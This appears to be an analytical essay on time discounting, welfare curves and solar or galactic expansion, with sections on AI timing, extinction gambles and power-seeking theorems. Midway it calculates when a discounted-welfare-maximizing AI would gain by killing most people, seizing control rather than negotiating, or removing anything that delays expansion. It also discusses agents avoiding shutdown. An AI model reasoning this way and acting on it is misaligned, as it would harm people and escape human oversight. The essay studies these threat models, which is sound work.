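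Even with a growing population, the value of some goals might not rise in proportion to resources. Sandberg and colleagues point out that distant parts of an intergalactic civilization eventually lose contact with each other, so if value depends on sharing knowledge across the whole civilization, expanding far beyond one supercluster adds little. This hardly matters at ordinary discount rates, because they already make the value of other galaxies negligible.

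### The curve or the discount rate

With 30% growth, the welfare curve matters far more than the discount rate. Raising δ from 0.1% to 5%, a range that includes nearly all specialists' views and extends beyond them, divides the value under linear welfare by about 150. Keeping δ at 5% and switching from linear to logarithmic welfare divides it by 17 billion. Two agents who agree about the curve but disagree about the discount rate will therefore usually agree on whether the Sun's output is something to want very badly or a large but ordinary improvement.

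Growth at historical rates reverses this. At 3% growth and a 5% discount rate, the total is 2.5 status quo streams if welfare is linear in resources and 1.6 if it is logarithmic, so the choice between them makes little difference. Cutting the discount rate to 1% raises the linear total to over a billion, but the logarithmic total only to 4.

If welfare is logarithmic in resources, the size of the cosmos also matters little. Even with no discounting and no delay, all the power in the affectable universe would make a fixed population 78 times as well off as today, compared with 32 times for the Sun alone. With discounting, the speed of growth in the first few decades matters most. When growth lasts much longer than 1/δ years, the formula above approaches 1 + g/δ, which doesn't depend on the final amount of resources.

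A ceiling on each person's welfare limits total welfare only if the number of people is also limited, so we don't need to settle on one welfare curve for everyone. The result for a welfare-maximizing agent depends mainly on whether it would create new lives and count them. An agent that does either, even on a small scale, is close to the linear column.

### Discounting by experienced time

A mind running on a computer could think much faster than a human brain. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in which a copy of a brain runs a thousand times faster than the original, so the outside world would appear to it a thousand times slower. If such a mind runs S times as fast as a human brain and discounts at a rate of δ per year it experiences, its discount rate per calendar year is Sδ.

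PhilGoetz applies this to the model of a flat galaxy. If weights halve every ten experienced years and minds run a hundred times faster, the weights halve every 37 calendar days. The first ten calendar years then contain all but 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total value. This figure is correct, unlike the post's figure for minds at ordinary speed. Half the value arrives within five months and 99% within 15 months. For a civilization starting from the Sun, the nearest star's stream would be worth less than a trillionth of the Sun's, even with ships traveling at light speed.

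For fast minds, the Sun's output could also be worth less than the status quo stream. The two are worth the same when Sδ equals the break-even rate δ*, so the Sun's output is worth less if the speed-up S exceeds δ*/δ.

| δ per experienced year | Sun's output after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 610 times human speed | 310 times | 31 times |
| 0.5% | 120 times | 61 times | 6 times |
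| 1% | 61 times | 31 times | 3 times |
| 5% | 12 times | 6 times | Below human speed |

These are modest speeds for a computer. In the comments, PhilGoetz calls a thousandfold speed-up conservative. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, notes that signals in circuit boards can travel millions of times faster than signals between neurons. At a million times human speed, even the Stern Review's discount rate of 0.1% would halve the weight on welfare every six hours.

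But PhilGoetz has no good reason to multiply this particular rate by the speed of thought, because it comes from returns on investment. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman 2010), written in 1978 as a joke with correct mathematics, shows why such a rate follows the calendar. Suppose a merchant ships goods to another planet and back at 99% of light speed, and the trip takes 20 years at home but less than three on board. At 5% interest, the merchant would need a profit of 165% to match the return on a bond over 20 years, but only about 15% over the time on the ship. The merchant needs the 165%, because the money could have stayed in a bond at home and grown for 20 years. Thinking faster wouldn't make the bond mature sooner either. Fast minds might raise returns by making the whole economy grow faster, but that wouldn't raise δ.

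Pure impatience is a better candidate, since a long wait might bother a fast mind more. But impatience about one's own pleasures is a poor guide to how to weigh other people's welfare. Cowen makes this point about future generations, who do not experience a wait before they are born. If we discounted each person's welfare only for the time that person had waited for it, people born in a thousand years would start with full weight.

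### Fast minds on a calendar clock

If δ applies to calendar years, fast minds make the future more valuable because some of its welfare can come sooner. Suppose a store of fuel could support a population of digital minds for 1,000 years at human speed. With a 1% annual discount rate, those years have an average weight of 0.10. If the minds run a hundred times faster and use the same energy for each experienced year, they have the same experiences in ten calendar years. The average weight rises to 0.95, which makes the fuel more than nine times as valuable.

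The same approach doesn't work with sunlight, which arrives at a fixed rate. The gain would instead come from completing the swarm sooner. If fast engineers cut the preparation for industrial expansion from 50 years to 5, the expansion's present value rises by 57% at a discount rate of 1% and more than ninefold at 5%. They could not shorten the time that mines and factories physically need.

The fuel example also assumes that a year of experience is worth the same at any speed. Mogensen disputes this. Experienced duration can't just be a belief about how long something lasted, since someone who mistakes six minutes of pain for five is no better off. On a more promising theory, time feels slow when thoughts run fast compared with outside events. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that a few seconds seemed like five minutes. Mogensen argues that faster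 thoughts don't by themselves make a pain worse, and concludes that no plausible theory so far shows why felt duration should matter in itself.

If only clock time counts, and a mind's energy use is proportional to its speed, then running everyone at a hundredth of human speed would support a hundred times as many minds and give a hundred times as much welfare for the same power. That is hard to accept. A commenter on *Welfare and felt duration*, a forum post about the paper, describes two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one in half the time. By clock time alone, the faster brain would suffer only half as much, which seems wrong. Mogensen may be right that "felt duration" is an unclear idea, but the amount of experience still seems to depend on how much happens in a mind as well as on how long it takes by the clock.

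### Skipping the wait

Shulman responds to PhilGoetz's speed-up by arguing that a mind that discounts by experienced time should freeze itself, in digital or cryonic storage, while self-replicating probes or the rest of society settle the galaxy. It would wake having experienced no time, so its discount factor would still be 1. Sandberg and colleagues rely on the same argument for their sleeping civilizations, which could also slow their minds instead of stopping them.

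Suppose a mind runs at a hundred times human speed, has a δ of 1% per experienced year, and gains access to the Sun's output after 100 calendar years. If it stays awake, it waits 10,000 experienced years, and the output is worth less than 10⁻³⁰ of the status quo stream. The output is worth the full 2 × 10¹³ streams if the mind pauses until then, because it experiences no delay.

The pause has to be safe, because a yearly chance h of never waking acts as the discount rate. If h is 1%, the sleeper in the example still expects about 7 trillion streams. With cubic growth and an h of 0.1%, the best time to wake is after about 3,000 years. With no risk, the sleeper would have no reason to wake while resources kept growing. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" and avoid it in their own case because the universe eventually stops getting colder.

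They attach two further conditions. The pause must not cause the sleeper to lose other goods, and the civilization needs enough coordination to overcome its members' different time preferences. Both are demanding, because a member that stays awake could take the sleepers' resources, and somebody or something has to do the building. Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) raises the second problem for a physical version of the pause, in which a traveler leaves a penny in a savings account, takes a very fast flight and returns as a billionaire. At 5% interest the penny needs about 500 years, or ten years on board at 99.98% of light speed. According to the post, people could in effect use fuel to lower their time preference, but it is unclear whether savings accounts would still pay interest if everyone got into a spaceship. For a sleeping civilization, the answer depends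 on whether automated industry can run without anyone awake.

This reply to PhilGoetz is convincing for an agent that mostly cares about its own experiences, but much less so for one that cares about everyone's welfare. An agent of the second kind that discounts at 1% per year of its own experienced time would give people living 500 years from now 1/148 the weight of people today if it stayed awake at human speed, and equal weight if it slept until then. The people are the same in both cases, which seems a good reason to discount their welfare by the calendar, if at all, and pausing gains nothing under calendar discounting. Shulman wouldn't adopt the plan either, and offers it to show where discounting by experienced time leads.

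### Discounting when travelers' clocks disagree

Relativity makes the choice of clock harder to avoid, because a traveler's clock and a clock at home can record different durations for the same journey. Cowen uses this to argue against discounting welfare at all. Astronauts who leave at nearly the speed of light could return millions of years later, having hardly aged. Cowen asks whether mission planners who discount should refuse them the fuel for a safe landing. At a δ of 0.1%, a landing a million years from now has a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, so discounting by Earth's calendar implies that the fuel isn't worth providing. Discounting by the astronauts' own clock avoids this result, but it gives their welfare far more weight than that of the people around them when they land.

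This shows that discounting has odd results, but not that it is inconsistent. An agent can use Earth's clock throughout and accept the odd results. The choice of clock makes little difference for the ships that engineers have studied. A ship's clock runs only 0.5% slow at a tenth of light speed and 13% slow at half of light speed. At 99% of light speed it runs seven times slower, which would raise the break-even rate for the Milky Way from about 0.075% to 0.5% a year if δ followed the travelers' time. Economists have begun to study the problem in markets. Carvalho and Gaspar (2021) review earlier work in *Relativistically into Finance* and calculate how time dilation would affect option prices.

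Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, uses the geometry of relativity to defend discounting. Lloyd argues that people owe more to those who share more of their "region of moral concern", meaning all the events they could still influence without exceeding the speed of light. A person living next week shares nearly all of that region with someone alive now, and a person living in 70 years shares less. Observers moving at different speeds agree about which events belong to each region, so discounting by overlap could avoid the need to choose a clock. But Lloyd leaves the objection from relativity for later work and doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap, since the regions may be infinite.

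Lloyd also rejects a constant rate, because it would make saving one person today worth more than saving a billion people far enough in the future. Lloyd proposes discount weights that level off above zero. If they never fell below one in a million, the Milky Way's output in 75,000 years would still count for 2 × 10¹⁸ times today's yearly welfare, under the linear assumption.

A natural way to measure the region is to count the galaxies in it. Galaxies become unreachable so slowly that someone living a billion years from now would still share about 80% of today's region. Discounting in proportion to this overlap would therefore have almost no effect over any period in which δ usually matters.

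## Whether the next few centuries are enough to justify drastic action

At a discount rate of 5%, the Sun's full output is worth 120 billion status quo streams if industry grows by 30% a year and total welfare rises in proportion to resources. A welfare-maximizing agent might therefore impose large, certain losses on people alive now for a small chance of capturing that output. The minimum chance that would justify those losses depends on the discount rate, the speed of growth and whether more resources mean more lives.

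### The smallest chance worth the whole status quo

Suppose an agent can give up the entire status quo stream, worth 1/δ, to raise the probability of a solar-scale expansion by p. The expansion starts after D years and then grows at g until it uses the Sun's full output, N times the power humanity uses now. The level period that follows is worth N^(1−δ/g) status quo streams if growth starts today, and the D-year wait multiplies this by e^(−δD). Gain and loss are equal at

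p* = N^(−(1−δ/g)) × e^(δD)

Above p*, the sacrifice has the higher expected value. A smaller sacrifice lowers the threshold in proportion, so an action that gives up 1% of the status quo stream only has to add 1% of p*.

The table sets D at 10 years. "None" means that even certain success would not be enough.

| δ per year | Linear welfare, 30% growth | Linear welfare, 3% growth | Logarithmic welfare, 30% growth | Logarithmic welfare, 3% growth |
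|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 18 trillion | 1 in 7.2 trillion | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1 in 6.5 trillion | 1 in 670 million | 5.5% | 28% |
| 5% | 1 in 74 billion | None | 24% | None |
| 20% | 1 in 3,700 | None | None | None |
| 30% | None | None | None | None |

Under the linear assumption, if growth is 30%, there is some chance that would justify the sacrifice as long as δ is below 27%. If growth is 3%, the limit on δ is just under 3%.

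The logarithmic columns assume a population of today's size, whose members get richer as resources grow. They include welfare during the growth years, which supplies much of the value in the logarithmic case, but the linear columns do not. Including it would change two of the linear "none" entries (δ = 30% with 30% growth, and δ = 5% with 3% growth) to thresholds of about 65%. Reinvestment would raise both thresholds.

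p has to cover every doubt about the expansion, including whether growth of 30% is possible at all. An agent that gives fast growth only a 1% chance, and discounts at 5%, needs an action that adds 1 in 740 million to the probability of success in the case where fast growth is possible. That is still a very low bar. Nor does the case for drastic action have to rest on tiny probabilities, which an agent might reasonably ignore. If an action adds a full percentage point, its expected gain at δ = 5% is 740 million status quo streams.

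### An AI that maximizes discounted welfare

PhilGoetz saw a consolation in discounting, arguing that caring about the future is also a problem because the distant future then overwhelms the present. An AI that didn't care about the future might neglect space, but it "won't kill 90% of the people on earth" just because they threaten its plans during a dangerous transition.

At the post's discount rate of 6.9%, whether the claim holds depends on how fast industry can grow. Killing 90% of people would remove at most 90% of the status quo stream. With linear welfare, 30% growth and a ten-year wait, the AI would gain on balance if the killing raised the chance of expansion by more than 1 in 9.4 billion. With 10% growth, the increase would have to exceed 1 in 6,700. Below about 7% growth, no increase would be enough, so the claim holds. It also mostly holds if welfare is logarithmic and the population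 is fixed, because the killing would then have to raise the chance by 34 percentage points even at 30% growth.

The post's model can't settle whether the next few centuries justify drastic action, because it assumes a civilization that already makes the best possible use of its local resources. It therefore leaves out the transition to that state and any threat to it. Discounting removes the value of distant galaxies, but the transition would happen within decades, and capturing the Sun's output might follow within a century.

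The AI should count only the difference its action makes, which can greatly reduce the stake. If people would probably build the swarm anyway and fill it with happy lives, an impartial welfare-maximizer gains little by displacing them. But if people had an 80% chance of succeeding and the AI could raise that to 81%, the one-percentage-point gain would be far above the thresholds in the linear columns for any δ of 5% or less with 30% growth. The gap would be similar if a human-led expansion produced 1% less welfare than an AI-led one from the same sunlight.

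The sign of the difference p is much harder to know than its size. An attack on humanity could make p negative by failing or by starting a war that destroys the factories. With thresholds this low, the lost welfare of present people hardly affects the calculation, and the AI chooses whatever gives expansion the best discounted chance. If that is cooperation, people are safe for as long as it remains the best option.

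Once the expansion is complete, keeping everyone alive at today's level of power use would take only one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. That is a good reason for an AI to look for a peaceful route, though leaving people the whole Earth would require it to give up more. If the AI could use the sunlight that strikes Earth for welfare, starting when the swarm is complete 112 years from now, that sunlight would be worth about 33 status quo streams at a 5% discount rate, 2,900 at 1%, and almost nothing at 20%.

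### What a year's delay costs

Discounting changes the motive for drastic action as well as its strength. Without discounting, a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the value at stake, which is why Ord rejects a "grand strategy of haste". With an annual discount rate of δ, the same delay loses about a fraction δ of that value.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) makes the best-known argument for patience. It concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed, even though delaying space settlement loses many potential lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could power computers running simulated human minds, every second of delay in settling them would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even with ten billion biological humans per star, the loss is over ten trillion lives a second. But galaxies last for billions of years,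 while any delay that people can affect lasts for years or decades. Cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by a single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord's figure gives 50 million years.

Bostrom remarks that some discounting "could be accommodated without changing the conclusion". This applies to the first half of his argument, which concludes that delay wastes an enormous amount of value, but not to the second half, which weighs delay against risk. At a discount rate of 1%, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of one year.

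To see how an agent should trade speed against safety, suppose the expansion fails with probability x, and that safety work shrinks x at a rate of r a year. When the stake is enormous, the welfare of the waiting years is negligible, so the agent maximizes (1 − x)e^(−δt). Waiting pays while the chance of success grows by more than δ a year, and the best moment to start is when the risk has fallen to

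x* = δ/(δ + r)

N does not appear, so a larger prize doesn't make the agent any more or less careful about risk.

| δ per year | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Risk at which to start, if r is 10% a year | Wait, if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (loss of galaxies only) | 50 million years | 1 in 500 million | 193 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 1.0% | 39 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 9.1% | 17 years |
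| 5% | 10 weeks | 33% | 4 years |
| 20% | 18 days | 67% | None |

An agent that discounts at 1% is therefore cautious enough to wait 17 years to cut the risk from 50% to 9%. But it has a motive to get rid of anything that slows it down, and an agent that doesn't discount has almost no such motive. At δ = 5%, 30% growth and a ten-year wait, a further delay of about nine thousandths of a second loses as much value as the entire status quo stream provides. At δ = 20%, the equivalent delay is 12 hours.

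Discounting weakens the case for peaceful routes. Suppose a negotiated expansion has a 99% chance of success, while seizing control has a 90% chance but starts ten years sooner. An agent with no time preference negotiates. An agent with an annual discount rate δ above 0.95% seizes control, since the loss to present people is too small relative to the stake to change its choice. The undiscounting agent would need less of an advantage to justify drastic action, because it places a higher value on the prize, but it is also more willing to take the slow route. Which agent is more dangerous to people depends on whether people mainly threaten the expansion or mainly delay it.

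Some critics of prioritizing safety don't discount the future at all. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can improve the long-run future without reducing existential risk, so focusing only on that risk can lead to harmful decisions. The paper holds that an exclusive focus would be justified if likely futures fell into two groups of sharply different value.

### Timing when only present people count

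*Astronomical Waste* made an exception for utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They need some of those people to live long enough to benefit, so they must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out this exception in detail for existing people and the question of when to launch AI far more capable than humans.

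In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch cuts death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

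Discounting at a yearly rate δ of 3% sharply lowers that limit to 1 − (m₁ + δ)/(m₀ + δ), or about 44%, where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Discounting makes most of the extra centuries count for little but barely reduces the value of the years that people might lose.

Bostrom finds that discounting can push in either direction once people can choose the date. If superintelligence only lengthens life, a higher δ favors a later launch. If it also makes life much better, a higher δ favors an earlier one, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. The point where the effect reverses follows from the model. Let life after the launch be k times as good as before, and let the risk shrink at r a year. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to

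x* = (m₀ + δ − (m₁ + δ)/k)/(m₀ + δ + r)

The risk at which people should launch rises with the discount rate δ if k, the number of times better life gets, is above 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r, and falls with δ otherwise. With r at 10% and Bostrom's death rates, this threshold is k = 1.24, so discounting raises the acceptable risk if life gets more than about a quarter better. If life gets ten times better, people who don't discount should launch at a risk of 20%, and people who discount at 3% should launch at 34%. If life gets no better, the figures are 19% and 16%.

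For very large k, the formula approaches (m₀ + δ)/(m₀ + δ + r), which is the last section's rule for an enormous stake with the death rate added to the discount rate. Bostrom likewise notes that the effect of quality levels off, so even a life thousands of times better would not always justify launching at once. According to Bostrom, a 2021 model by Binder has a similar optimum, where safety improves proportionally as fast as background risk accumulates.

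Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study the real thing. For many inputs, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By the same rule, an agent with a δ of 5% should pause if the risk is 20% and halving each year, but not if it is shrinking by only a tenth each year.

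These models describe present people taking risks for their own benefit, so the models are a poor guide to an agent that would sacrifice those people for others. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the analysis from an impersonal perspective, which would count possible future people, "might never get done".

### When the discount rate cancels out

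Some gambles with extinction have the same answer at every discount rate. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance h of killing everyone. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. After T years' worth of use, expected welfare is proportional to

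e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × 1/δ

where c₀ is today's consumption and u(c) is the welfare it produces. The factor 1/δ multiplies everything, so it has no effect on the best T. The planner should stop when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. If h is 1%, g/h is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10.

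How long that takes depends on η, the number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| η | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 (as in DICE) | 2.25-fold | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for 1.5 uses Jones's formula with the value from DICE, and the other rows are Jones's own results. If h is 2% instead of 1%, g/h falls to 5, and the planner shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones made up both values of h for illustration. Since moving from one to the other changes the result from a one in three gamble to an outright ban, the model provides little guidance without a good estimate of the danger.

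Ord was surprised that the discount rate disappeared, and generalized the result in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*. Let u(t) be the welfare of a typical person at time t, n(t) the population and d(t) any discount factor, exponential or not. The value of the future is

V = ∫u(t)n(t)d(t)dt

Now suppose a risky technology multiplies u(t) by k at every date if humanity survives, and humanity survives with probability s. The expected value is skV, which equals V when s = 1/k. A technology that makes life ten times better would therefore justify up to a 90% chance of extinction. This threshold does not depend on the discount rate, population growth, or any later extinction risk that the choice leaves unchanged.

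Ord finds that result disconcerting and adds that the deal may be bad even if it is better than nothing. A person dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells one for a dollar. Slower, more careful development may likewise be a better option. Ord concedes, though, that the tradeoff between years of delay and the probability of extinction depends on discounting.

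A solar-scale expansion fails Ord's condition because the gain takes time to arrive. If the Sun's output were available immediately, the threshold would be 1/N at every discount rate. Growth takes T = ln N/g years after the initial wait, and the formula for p* can be rewritten as

p* = (1/N) × e^(δ(T + D))

Discounting affects the threshold only through the exponential factor. Over 112 years, this factor raises the threshold 270-fold at δ = 5% and about five-billion-fold at δ = 20%. Faster growth brings the answer closer to Ord's.

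A commenter on Ord's essay expects over 10²⁰ years of experience per calendar year within five years of an AI takeoff, for example because of a Dyson sphere. That is over ten billion times what humanity has now, and five years at a 20% discount rate would remove only 63% of its value. The commenter also thinks most of the risk is that AIs or some undesirable group of people end up in control, rather than that humanity goes extinct. If AI preferences have no value, nearly everything depends on people keeping control, so people who accept the linear assumption have as strong a reason to resist an AI's takeover as the AI might have to attempt one. The commenter's timetable is far faster than any of the industrial estimates discussed earlier, but the argument would hold at a fraction of that speed.

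### When the discount rate matters again

In Jones's richer model, consumption grows over time with or without AI. AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when it is adopted, and Jones asks how large that risk can be before adoption is a mistake.

| η | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | The same, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
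| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a small gamble when η is 2 or more, because welfare per person then has a ceiling. If death rates don't change, the largest acceptable risk in the infinite case is

1/(1 + (η − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (η − 1)g₀/m)

where v is today's value of a year of life, g₀ is growth without AI, and m is the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. With η = 2, v = 6 and g₀ = 2%, the limit is 0.7% if m is 0.1%, 7.1% if m is 2%, and 12% if m is 10%. It never exceeds 14%. Impatient planners accept more risk because ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling anyway, and only an impatient planner much minds how long that takes.

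Lower death rates reverse the effect. When Jones cuts the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk with η = 2 rises from 30% to 91%. Longer lives mean more people are alive at any time, so this part of the gain grows linearly with the number of lives and has no ceiling. Jones's model therefore differs from the linear columns of the first table much less in how it discounts than in whether the gain takes the form of richer lives or more lives.

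A planner who discounts also has good reason to pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, discounts by 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and spending could halve it, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across a wide range of inputs, the best level averages above 8%, though it can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

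Decisions about dangerous technology in general may depend on whether the future is worth more than a century of present welfare. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of faster science against the risk of engineered pandemics. In one version of the model, which uses domain experts' extinction forecasts, speeding up science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare. The status quo stream is worth exactly that at a δ of 1%. But forecasters with strong track records put the yearly extinction risk 140 times lower, and by their estimates the future would have to be worth far more for faster science to be a mistake.

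Clancy also describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can lower the total risk. Richer societies spend more on protection, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period enough to make up for the higher risk in each year.

### Risk aversion and moral constraints

Bostrom observes in the 2026 paper that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. An agent could be similarly cautious about total welfare. Bostrom models this with a standard curve in which the value of total welfare W is proportional to W^(1−a), taking a = 0.26 from research on health choices. For an all-or-nothing gamble with the status quo at δ = 5% and 30% growth, that much caution raises the threshold from 1 in 74 billion to about 1 in 110 million, which would still hardly restrain anyone. If a is 1 or more, zero welfare is infinitely bad, so the agent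 refuses any gamble that might lead to it. This protects the human species better than it protects most people, because the agent could avoid a total loss by sparing a few.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's 2026 paper on different grounds, arguing that nobody should take such a gamble on behalf of humanity without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Haggstrom also doubts that people's preferences are mainly about their own discounted well-being, since many care about future generations and would balk at even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life.

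This objection is strong against a government or company using the calculation to guide policy. It wouldn't deter an agent that only maximizes welfare, because such an agent doesn't recognize consent as a separate requirement. Adding a penalty for harming people without consent wouldn't reliably help. At δ = 5% and 30% growth, an action that adds one in a million to the chance of expansion is worth 74,000 status quo streams, and the penalty would have to exceed that. A constraint can protect people from an agent with this much at stake only if it rules actions out regardless of the gain.

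### Discount factors and power-seeking in trained agents

All of this describes an ideal maximizer. Researchers have also formally studied how discounting affects power-seeking by agents in general, mostly in simple mathematical environments. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as roughly the average reward the agent could obtain from there onward, across many possible goals.

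"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in environments with certain symmetries, which often arise where an agent can be shut down, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open. In the paper's main example, this tendency disappears if rewards are identically distributed and the discount factor γ is 0, so that the agent considers only the next reward. The paper also proves that agents tend to steer toward larger sets of possible final states, but this result applies to agents that maximize average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1.

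Discounting also affects which states are powerful. In one state of the example, the agent can stay put or alternate with a second state, but cannot remain in the second. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the power of this state is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which falls from 0.67 when γ is near 0 to 0.58 when it is near 1. A dead end has a power of 0.5 at every γ. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that short-sighted agents may gather power that is useful soon, while far-sighted ones gather power that lasts.

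Yearly discount rates that seem high to an economist are low by this standard. If each step takes a day, a δ of 20% a year corresponds to a γ of 0.9995. An agent with a γ of 0.99 and one-second steps halves the weight of a reward for every 69 seconds of delay. It would have no reason to build a Dyson swarm, but it might still have a reason to avoid being switched off in the next minute.

The theorems cover optimal policies, and trained systems are not optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis to agents that learn some goal consistent with their training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument replaces the assumption of optimality with one about what the agent learns. Turner has since cautioned that trained policies do not optimize reward. It remains an open question whether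 the most advanced systems internally treat shutdown as undesirable.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even sound theorems of this kind would not show that AI will disempower humanity. Power can be useful for many goals without every agent pursuing it regardless of the harm. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. The argument needs agents that value some goal so much that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering everyone, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping". Examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems. When Thorstad told a language model to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to infect people with tumors to speed up the research.

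A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad's main point is still good, and it shows what is special about the welfare-maximizer in this section. An agent with linear welfare, fast growth and a 5% discount rate has rapid swamping built in, since it values the Sun's output at tens of billions of times everything people now have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the opposing view. The idea that power is useful for most goals predicts little in many situations, because an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they give. It predicts more when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, and controlling the first self-expanding industry in the solar system might offer that chance.
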